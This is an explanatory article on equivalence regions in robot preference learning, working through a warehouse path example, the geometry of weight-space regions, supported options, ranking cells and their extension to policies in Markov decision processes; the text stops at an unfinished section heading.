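# Equivalence regions: grouping reward weights that produce the same optimal behaviour when learning from users

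## A planner, a weighted sum and a user who compares options

An equivalence region is a set of reward weights that all lead a planner to the same choice. The term comes from robot learning, where a machine often has to plan for a person whose priorities it does not know. The machine usually scores its options with a weighted sum. It measures a few properties of each option, multiplies each measurement by a weight that represents how much the person cares about that property, and adds up the results. There are infinitely many possible weights but often only a handful of sensible options, so large sets of weights give the same option the highest score. The machine can therefore choose well if it knows which set the person's weights belong to, even if it does not know their exact values.

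A feature is a measured property of an option, such as travel time or the metres driven inside a restricted zone. A user's weight vector is a list of numbers that set how much each feature counts for that user. It can be pictured as a point in weight space, which has one axis per weight. An option's cost is the weighted sum of its features, and the planner looks for the option with the lowest cost. Many papers use a reward to be maximised instead, which is the same sum with its sign reversed.

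### The warehouse

Take a robot that has to cross a warehouse in which the user has marked two restricted zones on the map. The zones are not walls. The user would rather keep the robot out of them, but might put up with a shortcut that saves enough time. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, studied this kind of setting, with industrial floors on which users had drawn areas of avoidance, one-way roads and speed limits. The small version here has four paths:

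| Path | Time (seconds) | Units driven in zone 1 | Units driven in zone 2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 0 | 40 + 2·w1 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 3 | 30 + 3·w2 |
| D | 20 | 2 | 3 | 20 + 2·w1 + 3·w2 |

Both weights lie between 0 and 20. A weight of w1 = 4 means the user would accept up to four extra seconds of travel to avoid one unit of driving in zone 1. For a user with w1 = 4 and w2 = 12, the weighted sum is 60 for path A, 48 for B, 66 for C and 64 for D, so the robot should take B. A real map has far too many paths to list, but a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the one with the lowest sum once the weights are known, so the hard part is finding the weights.

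The formula assumes that the second unit in a zone counts exactly as much as the first, and that nothing outside the chosen features matters to the user. Wilde, Kulić and Smith give the example of an operator whose preferences change with the day of the week. No single pair of weights describes that person, so their answers would look erratic under the robot's model.

Time has no visible weight in the table because its weight is fixed at 1, which sets the scale. Suppose time had its own weight, w0, so that the cost of B was 40·w0 + 2·w1. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number would multiply the cost of every path by that number and leave their order unchanged (a negative number would reverse the order). A user with weights (1, 4, 12) therefore ranks all possible paths the same way as a user with weights (2, 8, 24), and a convention is needed to choose one vector to represent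 both.

Setting w0 to 1 expresses the other weights in seconds per unit, which people can interpret, but it cannot represent a user who does not care about time at all. Other conventions are common. Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, rescales non-negative weights to sum to 1, which turns (1, 4, 12) into roughly (0.06, 0.24, 0.71). *CRED* (2026), a method for learning a robot's reward from comparisons, uses weight vectors of length 1, which gives roughly (0.08, 0.32, 0.95) for the same user. The user's ranking is the same in all three cases, but the weights differ, so anyone comparing weights across papers has to check the convention first.

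### Why ask for comparisons

Wilde, Kulić and Smith say that users find it unintuitive to specify w1 and w2 directly. Few people know how many extra seconds they would accept to avoid a metre of restricted floor. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about rewards in general. They add that people also struggle to demonstrate the behaviour they want when the machine is, say, a robot arm with many joints.

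People can easily draw a forbidden zone, but the zone is a poor guide to what they want if it doesn't show how bad it would be to enter it. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) had participants draw traffic rules for a simulated industrial facility and then choose between pairs of paths, some of which broke those rules. Nearly all of them accepted alternatives to the paths their own rules had produced. The revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average, after at most 20 choices per person.

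Some direct evidence also suggests that comparing is easier than scoring. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people per task. Some participants gave a number for each item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons to mark both groups the same way. On distances between cities, the people who compared got 17% wrong and took a median of 84 seconds, while those who gave numbers got 46% wrong and took a median of 305 seconds. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, although the error rates for rating advertising taglines were close, at 29% and 31%.

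Two things limit how far this finding carries over. First, a comparison yields only a single bit, so a person has to answer more questions, and in the statistical analysis by Shah and colleagues, comparisons do better only when their noise is low enough. Second, people in the experiments mostly judged quantities such as ages and areas, not how much they cared about something. The finding probably extends to weights, since putting a number on a weight seems stranger than putting one on the distance between two cities, but the experiments did not test this.

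Some pairs are also easier to compare than others. In the user study for *CRED*, participants rated the ease of choosing at 6.0 on a seven-point scale when CRED selected the pairs, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for two other methods. Most researchers, including Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, use pairs because choosing among many alternatives at once is more demanding.

### What one answer rules out

Suppose the robot shows the user paths A and B, and the user picks B. If the user chose according to their own weights, B cannot cost more than A:

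40 + 2·w1 ≤ 60, which means w1 ≤ 10.

Weight space can be drawn as a square, with w1 running from 0 to 20 along the bottom and w2 from 0 to 20 up the side. The user's answer means that their weights lie to the left of the vertical line w1 = 10. If they had picked A, their weights would lie to the right of it, and if they found the two paths equally good, their weights would lie on the line.

Asking the user to compare A and D divides the square along a slanted line. If the user chooses D, then 20 + 2·w1 + 3·w2 ≤ 60, or 2·w1 + 3·w2 ≤ 40. The weights that satisfy this form a triangle in the lower left corner that covers a third of the square. If the user chooses A, the other two thirds remain.

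The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write t for a path's time, φ for the list of units it drives in each zone, and w for the weight vector. A preference for path i over path j means tᵢ + φᵢ·w ≤ tⱼ + φⱼ·w, and hence

(φᵢ − φⱼ)·w ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ.

The inequality is linear in w because the cost is. The weights that make its two sides equal form a flat boundary, which is a line when there are two weights, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more. Each side of the boundary is a half-space. The robot fixes the boundary's position and tilt when it picks the pair, and the user's answer determines only which side w is on.

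Each answer gives an inequality, and the true weights must satisfy all of them. The user with w1 = 4 and w2 = 12 would prefer B to A and A to D, which leaves the part of the square where w1 ≤ 10 and 2·w1 + 3·w2 ≥ 40. Linear programming, the standard method for problems with linear constraints, can routinely find a point in such a set. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses linear programming to learn weights from error-free preferences.

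Users make mistakes, and a robot that treated every answer as certain could permanently rule out the true weights after one wrong answer. Bayesian updating is the usual remedy. The robot gives each hypothesis about the user a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed answer under that hypothesis, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the robot starts out considering w1 < 10 and w1 > 10 equally likely, and the user's accuracy p (the probability that an answer agrees with their own weights) is 0.9. One choice of B over A raises the probability of w1 < 10 from 0.5 to 0.9. A second, independent choice of B raises it to about 0.99, whereas a choice of A would return it to 0.5. Wilde, Kulić and Smith require only that p be above one half. Many other learning methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers become more reliable as the gap in reward between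 the two options grows. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, starts from that model and adds a factor for features the person did not attend to. Scale matters again under Bradley–Terry, because doubling all the weights doubles every gap. Users with weights (1, 4, 12) and (2, 8, 24) still rank the paths alike, but under the model the second user is less likely to make mistakes.

Each answer gives the robot at most one bit of information, so it should not waste questions. In active learning, the learner picks each question based on the answers so far. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) describes the usual loop: start with a probability distribution over the weights, generate a question, update the distribution on the answer, and repeat. Once the robot is nearly sure that w1 is below 10, another question about A and B would teach it almost nothing, while one about A and D might still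 teach it a lot. Methods differ in how they score a candidate question. Sadigh and colleagues look for the question that removes the most volume from the space of possible reward functions. *Asking Smarter Questions* maximises the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights.

### Where the idea came from

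Researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, knew by 1955 that a whole range of weights can share one best solution, long before any of these robots existed. In *The computational algorithm for the parametric objective function*, Gass and Saaty (1955) gave a systematic way to find all the solutions that appear in a linear program with two objectives as their relative weight varies. A companion paper from the same year, *Parametric Objective Function (Part 2)*, outlined the extension to several parameters.

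Sensitivity analysis and multi-objective optimisation then developed the idea in parallel. Sensitivity analysis studies how far the inputs of a problem can move before its best solution changes. Multi-objective optimisation deals with problems where no option is best on every count. The weighted sum is one of its basic tools, and according to *ParetoChat* (2026), Zadeh introduced it to the field in 1963. Both fields have names for the set of weights at which a given solution is optimal. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025) call it a critical region in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems*, where the objective has the same form as the warehouse's, with one unweighted term plus weighted others. Bachtler calls it a weight set component.

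Researchers began to consider people with unknown weights in the 1970s. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, assumed a decision maker who could not write down their utility function but could answer yes-or-no questions about trade-offs. Their method turned the answers into constraints on the weights. Charnetski and Soland (1978), in *Multiple‐attribute decision making with partial information*, came even closer to equivalence regions. They assumed decision makers could give only ordinal information about their weights, such as which criterion matters more, and found the set of weight vectors consistent with it. They then divided that set into regions according to which action is best, and suggested the action with the largest region.

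*Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction*, a 2018 conference paper by Wilde, Kulić and Stephen Smith, introduced the name "equivalence region" to robot learning and tied the regions to the sensitivity analysis of shortest paths. The same researchers' 2019 paper gave each region a probability and used those probabilities to choose questions. Most of the geometry already existed, and the robotics work put it to use by treating the regions as hypotheses that a robot tests by asking questions.

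The warehouse example shows why that might be worth doing. The user with w1 = 4 and w2 = 12 wants path B, at a cost of 48. A colleague with w1 = 8 and w2 = 18 minds zone 1 twice as much and zone 2 1.5 times as much, and also wants path B, at a cost of 56. The robot could tell the two apart by asking them to choose between C and D. The first user would pick D (64 against 66), and the colleague would pick C (84 against 90). But both prefer B to C and D, so the robot would still take B for each of them after asking. This raises the question of whether the robot must learn the weights or only which path has the lowest cost under them.

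## What an equivalence region is and what shape it has

If the robot only needs the optimal path, it can treat all the weights that lead to that path as one hypothesis about the user. Wilde and colleagues (2019) call two weight vectors equivalent if the same path is optimal for both. The equivalence region of a vector is the set of all vectors equivalent to it. The user's weights (4, 12) and the colleague's weights (8, 18) are equivalent.

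A year earlier, Wilde, Kulić and Smith had compared features instead of paths. They called two weight vectors equivalent if their best paths have the same travel time and the same number of units driven in each zone. This definition covers a case that the later wording leaves open, because two routes through different aisles can have exactly the same features. Such routes score the same under every possible user's weights, so learning about the weights could never separate them, and it makes sense to count them as one option.

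### Where paths tie

An equivalence relation has to be transitive, meaning that if x is equivalent to y and y is equivalent to z, then x is equivalent to z. Otherwise it doesn't sort things into separate groups. The 2019 definition isn't transitive where paths tie. At (10, 15), paths A and B are both optimal because they tie for the lowest total, 60. At (15, 15) only A is optimal, and at (5, 15) only B is. So (10, 15) is equivalent to both (15, 15) and (5, 15), but those two aren't equivalent to each other because they have no optimal path in common.

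Taken literally, the definition makes the region of (10, 15) the set of all weights for which A or B is optimal. This set covers more than half of the square and is not convex. It contains (5, 8), where B is optimal, and (19, 11), where A is optimal, but not their midpoint (12, 9.5), where only path C is optimal.

In their 2020 user study, Wilde and colleagues instead called a set of weights a region if all its members are equivalent to one another. This keeps (15, 15) and (5, 15) apart, but it allows a region whose members have no optimal path in common. Paths A and B tie at (10, 15), A and C tie at (15, 10), and B and C tie at (7.5, 25/3). Any two of these points share an optimal path, so the three count as a region, yet no path is optimal for all three. The definition also doesn't require the set to be as large as possible, so part of a region would also count as one.

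One repair is a tie-breaking rule that makes the planner return exactly one path for each weight vector, so that "the planner returns the same path" is a transitive relation. The 2019 paper already assumes a deterministic planner of this kind. In the 2020 study, the researchers also kept the reward for using a marked road slightly below the level at which driving along its shortest stretch would be free, so that the planner would settle ties in favour of routes with fewer edges. The rule needs to be consistent. If the planner always picks A over B in a tie, B's region loses the shared border but stays convex. If the outcome depends on the order in which the planner searches the map, parts of the border could go to either path.

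Another fix is to call two weight vectors equivalent only if they have the same *set* of optimal paths. This is a proper equivalence relation, and it groups (10, 15) with the other points where exactly A and B tie, but it creates more groups. The warehouse would have eleven: four regions with area, five line segments where two paths tie, and two single points where three paths tie.

The usual choice is to ignore the borders. A line has no area, so a weight vector picked at random from a smooth distribution over the square has zero probability of falling on one. *A task-based approach to parallel parametric linear programming solving* (2020) calls this kind of division, in which regions may overlap only at their borders, a quasi-partition. Interiors can still overlap if a solver counts the same optimum more than once. *An Efficient Parametric Linear Programming Solver and Application to Polyhedral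 Projection* (2019) attributes this to degeneracy, which occurs when several solutions, or several internal descriptions of one solution, are optimal for the same weights. Merging options with identical features deals with the case of several solutions.

Ignoring borders is safe when measuring areas, but less safe inside a learning algorithm. In their 2018 paper, Wilde, Kulić and Smith let users answer that two paths are equally good, which places the weights on a line. Their algorithm also looks for new paths at the corners of the set of weights not yet ruled out, and many of these corners come from the user's earlier answers. For instance, after a user chooses B over A, one corner is (10, 20), where A and B tie.

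Defining a region for a path is cleaner. *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning* (Wilde, 2020) does so in an appendix on shortest paths, where a path's region is the set of all allowed weights for which that path is optimal. Multi-objective optimisation uses the same definition. A weight vector on the border between two regions then belongs to both, which causes no contradiction because the definition does not require us to say which vectors are equivalent to it.

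### The four regions of the warehouse

In symbols, the region of path i contains every w in the square for which

tᵢ + φᵢ·w ≤ tⱼ + φⱼ·w for every other path j.

For path A this gives three inequalities. A costs no more than B if w1 ≥ 10, and no more than C if w2 ≥ 10. It costs no more than D if 2·w1 + 3·w2 ≥ 40, but that adds nothing, because the left side is at least 50 whenever both weights are at least 10. The other regions follow in the same way:

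| Path | Weights for which it is optimal | Corners of the region | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | w1 ≥ 10 and w2 ≥ 10 | (10, 10), (20, 10), (20, 20), (10, 20) | 25% |
| B | w1 ≤ 10, w2 ≥ 20/3 and 3·w2 ≥ 2·w1 + 10 | (0, 20/3), (5, 20/3), (10, 10), (10, 20), (0, 20) | 31.25% |
| C | w1 ≥ 5, w2 ≤ 10 and 3·w2 ≤ 2·w1 + 10 | (5, 0), (20, 0), (20, 10), (10, 10), (5, 20/3) | 35.4% |
| D | w1 ≤ 5 and w2 ≤ 20/3 | (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 20/3), (0, 20/3) | 8.3% |

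Compared with path A, the shortcut through zone 1 saves 20 seconds for two units of driving in the zone, and the one through zone 2 saves 30 seconds for three, so both save 10 seconds per unit. A user who would give up more than 10 seconds per unit to avoid each zone wants A. Once the robot is already cutting through zone 2, adding zone 1 saves only another 10 seconds for two units, so D is worth it only for a user with w1 below 5. Adding zone 2 to path B saves 20 seconds for three units, which gives the limit of 20/3 on w2.

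The shares are a poor guide to how many users would want each path, because they depend on the upper limit and scale chosen for the weights. Raising the limit on both weights from 20 to 40 increases A's share from 25% to about 56% and reduces D's to about 2%, even though users' preferences stay the same. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 also changes the shares, because it stretches some parts of the picture more than others, although straight borders stay straight. Wilde and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that the volumes on the two sides of a dividing plane are not the probabilities that a user prefers one path or the other.

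### Why the regions are convex and share whole sides

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each inequality above keeps the points on one side of a straight line. These points form a half-space, which is convex, and so is the set of points that satisfy several such inequalities at once. In 2018, Wilde, Kulić and Smith used this argument to prove that equivalence regions are convex. Their proof relies on the fact that a map contains finitely many paths and each rival path contributes one half-space.

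This is because costs are linear in the weights. When two users' weights are blended in any proportion, the cost of every path blends in the same proportion. So if B costs no more than any other path for both users, the same is true for every blend of their weights. For example, (6, 15) is halfway between (4, 12) and (8, 18). At those weights B costs 52, the average of 48 and 56, and the other three paths cost 60, 75 and 77.

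The cost of each path can be pictured as a flat sheet above the square. A's sheet is level at a height of 60, B's rises to the right, C's rises towards the top of the square, and D's rises in both directions. A path's region is the part of the square where its sheet is lowest. The same structure appears in any road network with variable edge lengths. According to *Parametric shortest-path algorithms via tropical geometry* (2019), the space of parameters divides into cells with flat sides, and within each cell the shortest distances are linear functions of the parameters.

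Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call this division the weight set decomposition. Przybylski, Gandibleux and Ehrgott established its main properties in 2010 for problems with linear objectives and whole-number variables. Bachtler points out technical flaws in their proofs, but shows that the results hold and proves them in a more general form. The original proofs assume that the convex hull of the possible outcomes (all the outcomes plus every mixture of them) has flat sides, which isn't true of every problem they were meant to cover. Bachtler's proofs of convexity and of how regions meet require only that every weight vector has an optimal option and that the upper image is closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. The upper image consists of the hull and every point that is no better on any feature than some point in the hull. Any finite list of paths meets both conditions.

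Bachtler also proves that two regions always meet in a common face, which may be a side, a corner or nothing. If a weight vector in B's region lies on the line where B and C cost the same, then C also has the lowest cost there, so the vector is in C's region too. The same holds with B and C swapped, so both regions touch the line in exactly the same part. This rules out a pattern like a brick wall, where the long side of one brick rests against parts of two others.

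In the warehouse, the regions of B and C share the slanted segment from (5, 20/3) to (10, 10). A's region touches the upper end of that segment and D's the lower end, so the regions of A and D do not touch. If a user's weights drifted gradually from D's region to A's, the best path would have to change to B or C before it became A. Przybylski, Klamroth and Lacour (2019) call two options adjacent if their regions share a full side (*A Simple and Efficient Dichotomic Search Algorithm*), so A is adjacent to B and C but not to D.

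### Options that no weights select

Suppose the map also contains a path E, which takes 45 seconds and drives one unit in zone 1 and two in zone 2, so its cost is 45 + w1 + 2·w2. No weights in the square make E optimal, even though no other path is better on every feature: A is slower, B drives more in zone 1, C drives more in zone 2, and D drives more in both.

To see why, imagine a robot that takes B on 40% of its trips and C on the other 60%. On average it needs 34 seconds and drives 0.8 units in zone 1 and 1.8 in zone 2, all less than E. Its average cost is therefore lower than E's for any weights that aren't negative. B and C can't both have a higher cost than this average, so at least one of them always has a lower cost than E. In the picture of the sheets, E's sheet comes closest to the lowest one at the point (5, 20/3), where it is still 13⅓ seconds above it. E would have to take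 less than 31⅔ seconds to get its own region.

An option is supported if it is optimal for at least one allowed weight vector, and E is unsupported. *Output-sensitive Complexity of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization* (2016) expresses the same idea using mixtures of options. A solution is supported if it remains efficient after mixtures are added, where "efficient" means that nothing is at least as good on every feature and better on one. E is a corner of the convex hull of the five paths, on the side with worse feature values. Przybylski and colleagues describe unsupported outcomes as lying inside the convex hull, which is true of E only if the hull is extended to include every point worse than one already in it, as in Bachtler's upper image.

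A supported option can also have a region with no area. Consider a path F halfway between B and C, with 35 seconds, one unit in zone 1 and 1.5 in zone 2. Its weighted total is always the average of theirs, so F is optimal only where B and C tie, and its region is their shared border. Bachtler proves that, for a finite list, the options whose regions have full dimension are exactly the corners of the upper image, called extreme supported options. Any list that provides an optimum for every weight vector must include all of them but can leave out options like F.

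Bachtler notes that the literature has several conflicting definitions of "supported". Weights of zero are one source of trouble. A path that takes 20 seconds and drives five units in zone 1 and three in zone 2 is worse than D, but the two tie for a user with w1 = 0, who doesn't care about the extra driving in zone 1. Przybylski and colleagues avoid this by requiring every weight to be positive. Bachtler allows zeros so that the set of weights includes its edges, and must then separately require a supported option to be efficient.

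A weighted sum can't select E, but whether that matters depends on what the user wants. Someone who insists on at most one unit in zone 1 and at most two in zone 2 on every trip can choose only between A and E, and will take E because it is faster. This preference is reasonable, but no pair of weights represents it. A user who cares about averages over hundreds of deliveries has no reason to want E, because taking B on 40% of the trips and C on the rest is better on average on every feature.

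Przybylski and colleagues note that unsupported options can make up the majority of efficient solutions when the variables are whole numbers, for example when a robot either takes an aisle (1) or doesn't (0). In linear programs with continuous variables, every efficient solution is supported because mixtures of solutions are also solutions.

Bachtler bounds how much a planner can lose by considering only supported options. With two positive features to minimise, every option has a supported counterpart that is no worse on one feature and at most twice as bad on the other. With p features, the counterpart is no worse on at least one, and the factors on the features where it is worse add up to at most p. Path A is such a counterpart for E because it stays out of both zones and takes only a third longer. The guarantee is loose, though, and a user in a hurry may not accept A as a substitute.

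### The same best path, a different ranking

Users who agree on the best path can rank the other paths differently. The user with weights (4, 12) ranks the original four paths B, A, D, C, while the colleague with weights (8, 18) ranks them B, A, C, D. They are in the same equivalence region because they both rank B first, but they are in different ranking cells because a ranking cell is a set of weight vectors that put all the options in the same order.

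Four paths form six pairs, and each pair has a line on which its two paths are equally good. The six lines are w1 = 5, w1 = 10, w2 = 20/3, w2 = 10, 3·w2 = 2·w1 + 10 and 2·w1 + 3·w2 = 40. They divide the square into 16 ranking cells, compared with four regions. Much of the extra division comes from lines that continue past the region borders they help form. For example, the line w1 = 5 separates D's region from C's at the bottom of the square, then continues through the middle of B's region, where it separates the user's weights from the colleague's. The last line, on which A and D tie, forms no border because B or C is always better there.

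Four paths can be put in 24 orders, but eight of these never occur. Adding up the formulas shows that the total cost of A and D is 10 seconds more than the total cost of B and C, whatever the weights. So A can't have a lower cost than one of B and C while D has a lower cost than the other, which rules out those eight orders.

The cells are spread unevenly over the regions. For users whose best path is A, path D always comes last and only the order of B and C varies, so A's region has two cells. D's region also has two, with A always last. The regions of B and C have six each. All six orders of A, C and D occur within B's region, so a robot that has identified B as a user's best path can't infer which path they would rank second.

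Adding options can widen the gap between the number of ranking cells and the number of equivalence regions. Path E is never optimal, but it ranks above B for some users, such as one with weights (20, 5). Comparing E with the other four paths adds four lines to the square and raises the number of ranking cells from 16 to 31, while the number of equivalence regions with any area stays at four.

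## When different weights lead to the same behaviour

The warehouse has large equivalence regions partly because it has so few paths. Real planners choose from more paths, but a robot that searches a map of nodes and edges can still return only finitely many routes without loops. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, describe how the quality of the result, as judged by the user's true weights, stays constant over whole ranges of estimated weights and jumps where the planner switches paths. For the user with weights (4, 12), if the robot knows w2 but not w1, every estimate of w1 below 10 produces path B, which has a cost of 48 under the user's true weights, and every estimate above 10 produces path A, which has a cost of 60. Raising the estimate from 9.9 to 10.1 therefore changes the path, but raising it from 4 to 9.9 or from 10.1 to 20 does not.

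### Features that cancel out

Some weights would make no difference however many paths the map had. Suppose every route out of the warehouse crosses the same loading bay, which the user has marked as zone 3. Each path includes two units in the bay, so each cost goes up by 2·w3 and the order of the paths stays the same. Only differences between features affect how two paths compare, and for zone 3 the difference is always zero. With a third axis for w3, the four regions of the square become four upright columns. The robot can't learn w3 from this map, but it doesn't need w3 to choose the best path there.

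Redundant features have a similar effect. If the robot drives through zone 1 at half a unit per second, the number of seconds it spends there is always twice the number of units it drives. If a designer includes both features, with weight w1 on units and w4 on seconds, the cost of every path includes (w1 + 2·w4) times the units driven. Users with (w1, w4) equal to (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) assign the same cost to every path if their other weights match.

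Redundancy can also depend on which options are available, so it is easy to miss. Suppose time has its own weight w0 again and path D is closed. Each of the other three paths takes 60 seconds minus 10 for every unit driven in either zone, so adding (1, 10, 10) to a user's weights adds 60 to the cost of A, B and C. Users with weights (1, 4, 12) and (2, 14, 22) therefore agree on the order of the three paths and even on the gaps between them. If D reopens, the same change in weights adds 70 to its cost, and the first user ranks D ahead of C while the second ranks D behind C.

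A direction in weight space makes no difference if moving along it changes the reward of every available option by the same amount, as it does in all these examples. Two users whose weights differ only along such a direction share a ranking cell as well as an equivalence region.

### Continuous choices and the effect of a constraint

When the robot can choose from a continuous range, equivalence regions may shrink to nothing. Imagine two workstations one metre apart and a robot that can park anywhere between them. It parks at distance x from the first and 1 − x from the second, and it minimises

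w·x² + (1 − w)·(1 − x)²,

where w says how much the user cares about the first workstation. The derivative is 2·w·x − 2·(1 − w)·(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1 − w. A user with w = 0.50 wants the robot at 0.50, a user with w = 0.51 wants it at 0.49, and no two weights have the same optimum. Each equivalence region is a single point, so finding the right region is exactly as hard as finding the right weight. (The robot can still do well with a rough estimate, because an error of 0.1 in w raises the user's cost by only 0.01, but that calls for a graded measure of error.)

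Now suppose a pillar is in the way, so that x has to be at least 0.3. Users with w above 0.7 would like the robot closer to the first workstation than the pillar allows. Their cost rises steadily as x increases from 1 − w, so their best option is x = 0.3. All weights from 0.7 to 1 now share this optimum, while each weight below 0.7 still has its own.

Plotting the two features against each other shows why the behaviour changes. Without the pillar, the points (x², (1 − x)²) form a smooth curve, and each weight selects the one point where a line of matching slope touches it. The pillar cuts the curve off at (0.09, 0.49), leaving a corner that lines of many different slopes can touch without crossing the curve. If a linear program, whose objective and constraints are all linear, has corners and an optimum, then at least one corner is optimal. In 1955, Gass and Saaty could therefore look for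 a finite list of solutions even though their variables were continuous.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot planning a route around an obstacle. Many weights lead to the same path, the tightest one that avoids a collision. The planner switches to the other side of the obstacle only when the weight on path length becomes high enough.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) reports signs of the same effect in a simulated driving task with continuous states and actions. A car shares the road with another vehicle, and the features describe the car's speed, distance from the other vehicle, lane position and orientation. The study compared 3,000 weight vectors, drawn uniformly at random, with a user's true weights. The weight error is ½(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so it ranges from 0 for the same direction to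 1 for opposite directions. The path error is the cost to the user of the path that is optimal for the sampled weights, divided by the cost of the user's own best path, minus 1. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors fell into an almost discrete set of values.

This is good evidence that many weights give that user equally good results, but weaker evidence that they give the same path, because two different paths can be equally good for a user. The cause of the clusters is also uncertain. Limits on steering or speed could hold the optimum at a corner, as the pillar does, and the choice of which side to pass the other car on could divide the paths into a few groups. But a numerical optimiser that gets stuck in one of a few local optima would produce a similar pattern, in which case the clusters would partly reflect the software.

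### From paths to policies

So far the robot has chosen a whole path and then driven it. If its wheels can slip or a pallet can block an aisle, it has to keep making decisions as it drives. A Markov decision process describes such a task with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. A policy assigns an action to every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected discounted total from any state. The convention in this literature is to maximise rewards, so the signs below are the reverse of those in the warehouse example.

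Suppose the reward in state s is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s). The expected total reward of a policy π is then w·μ, where μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature:

μ = E[φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + …].

A policy now replaces the path, and μ replaces the path's row in the table. Comparing π with each other policy gives one linear inequality, so the set of weights for which π is optimal is an intersection of half-spaces and is convex, as before. Time had a fixed weight of 1 in the warehouse, but here every term has a free weight, so every boundary passes through the origin. The region is therefore a cone, meaning that if it contains w, it also contains every positive multiple of w.

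One inequality per rival is far too many. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions in each cell has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and their condition needs only one-step deviations. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) In a one-step deviation, the robot takes some other action b once, in some state s, and follows π from then on. Write μ(s, b) for the feature totals that result. The policy is optimal exactly when

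w·(μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

For the 10 × 10 grid, that makes 300 inequalities.

Checking single deviations is enough, even though a rival policy could accept a loss now to set up a gain later, because μ(s, b) already includes everything that happens later under π. Suppose no single deviation helps from any state, and a robot follows a rival policy for two steps before returning to π. Its second step is a single deviation from the state the first step led to, so it would do at least as well to return to π after the first step. That leaves one deviation, which doesn't help either. The same argument reduces three steps to two, and so on for any number of steps. Whatever happens after n steps contributes at most a fixed multiple of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so following the rival forever can't beat π.

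Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition for a policy to be optimal when rewards depend only on the current state. The robot receives the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so that reward doesn't affect which action is best. The policy's action must therefore lead to next states whose average value is at least as high as that of the next states any other action leads to.

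Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the cone of a policy its behavioral equivalence class, and they work one out for a grid of two rows and three columns. The robot's task ends in the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white, with reward w0 for a white cell and w1 for the grey one. In the policy they study, a robot that starts in the top right cell takes the long way round through the bottom row to avoid the grey cell. With γ = 0.9, all the one-step inequalities reduce to two:

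w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539·w0.

If white cells paid a positive reward, the robot would do better never to finish. The other inequality comes from comparing the two routes out of the top right cell. The detour visits five white cells and the shortcut visits white, grey, white, so the detour is at least as good when

w0·(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴) ≥ w0 + γ·w1 + γ²·w0.

Cancelling the common terms and dividing by γ leaves w1 ≤ (1 + γ² + γ³)·w0, and the bracket equals 2.539. So the grey cell must be at least about 2.5 times as unpleasant as a white one. The cone covers 21.5 degrees of the plane, or 6% of all directions.

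### The reward that fits everything

Every policy's cone contains the origin, because when all the weights are zero, no action earns any reward and every policy is optimal. A learner that accepts any reward consistent with the observed behaviour could therefore return all-zero weights, which fit the behaviour perfectly but give no guidance. Ng and Russell treat this degeneracy as a key issue and suggest choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives.

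Constant rewards also make every policy optimal if the task never ends, because a reward of c per step gives every policy the same total, c/(1 − γ). If the task can end, a constant reward of −1 makes it best for the robot to finish quickly, and a constant +1 makes it best never to finish. With weights (−1, −1) in Brown and Niekum's grid, the robot goes straight through the grey cell, so these weights lie outside the cone.

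Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort policies into three groups: those that no non-zero reward makes optimal, those that can be optimal only in a tie, and those that some reward makes strictly best. When each state can have its own reward and the task never ends, the first group is empty, because any constant reward makes every policy optimal. Some policies can still be optimal only in a tie. For example, if a robot switches between two rooms at every step although it could stay put, its policy is optimal only when the rooms have the same reward. Otherwise, staying in the room with the higher reward is better. Path F in the warehouse was a similar case, since its region was only a border. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the first group can contain policies, because the features may rule out constant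 non-zero rewards. If the only feature marks the first room, switching is optimal only at weight zero, so it belongs to the first group.

When a policy is optimal only in a tie, the slightest error in a learner's estimate of the transition probabilities from data can break the tie. Komanduru and Honorio conclude that such cases would take infinitely many samples to settle.

### Choosing demonstrations that pin down a cone

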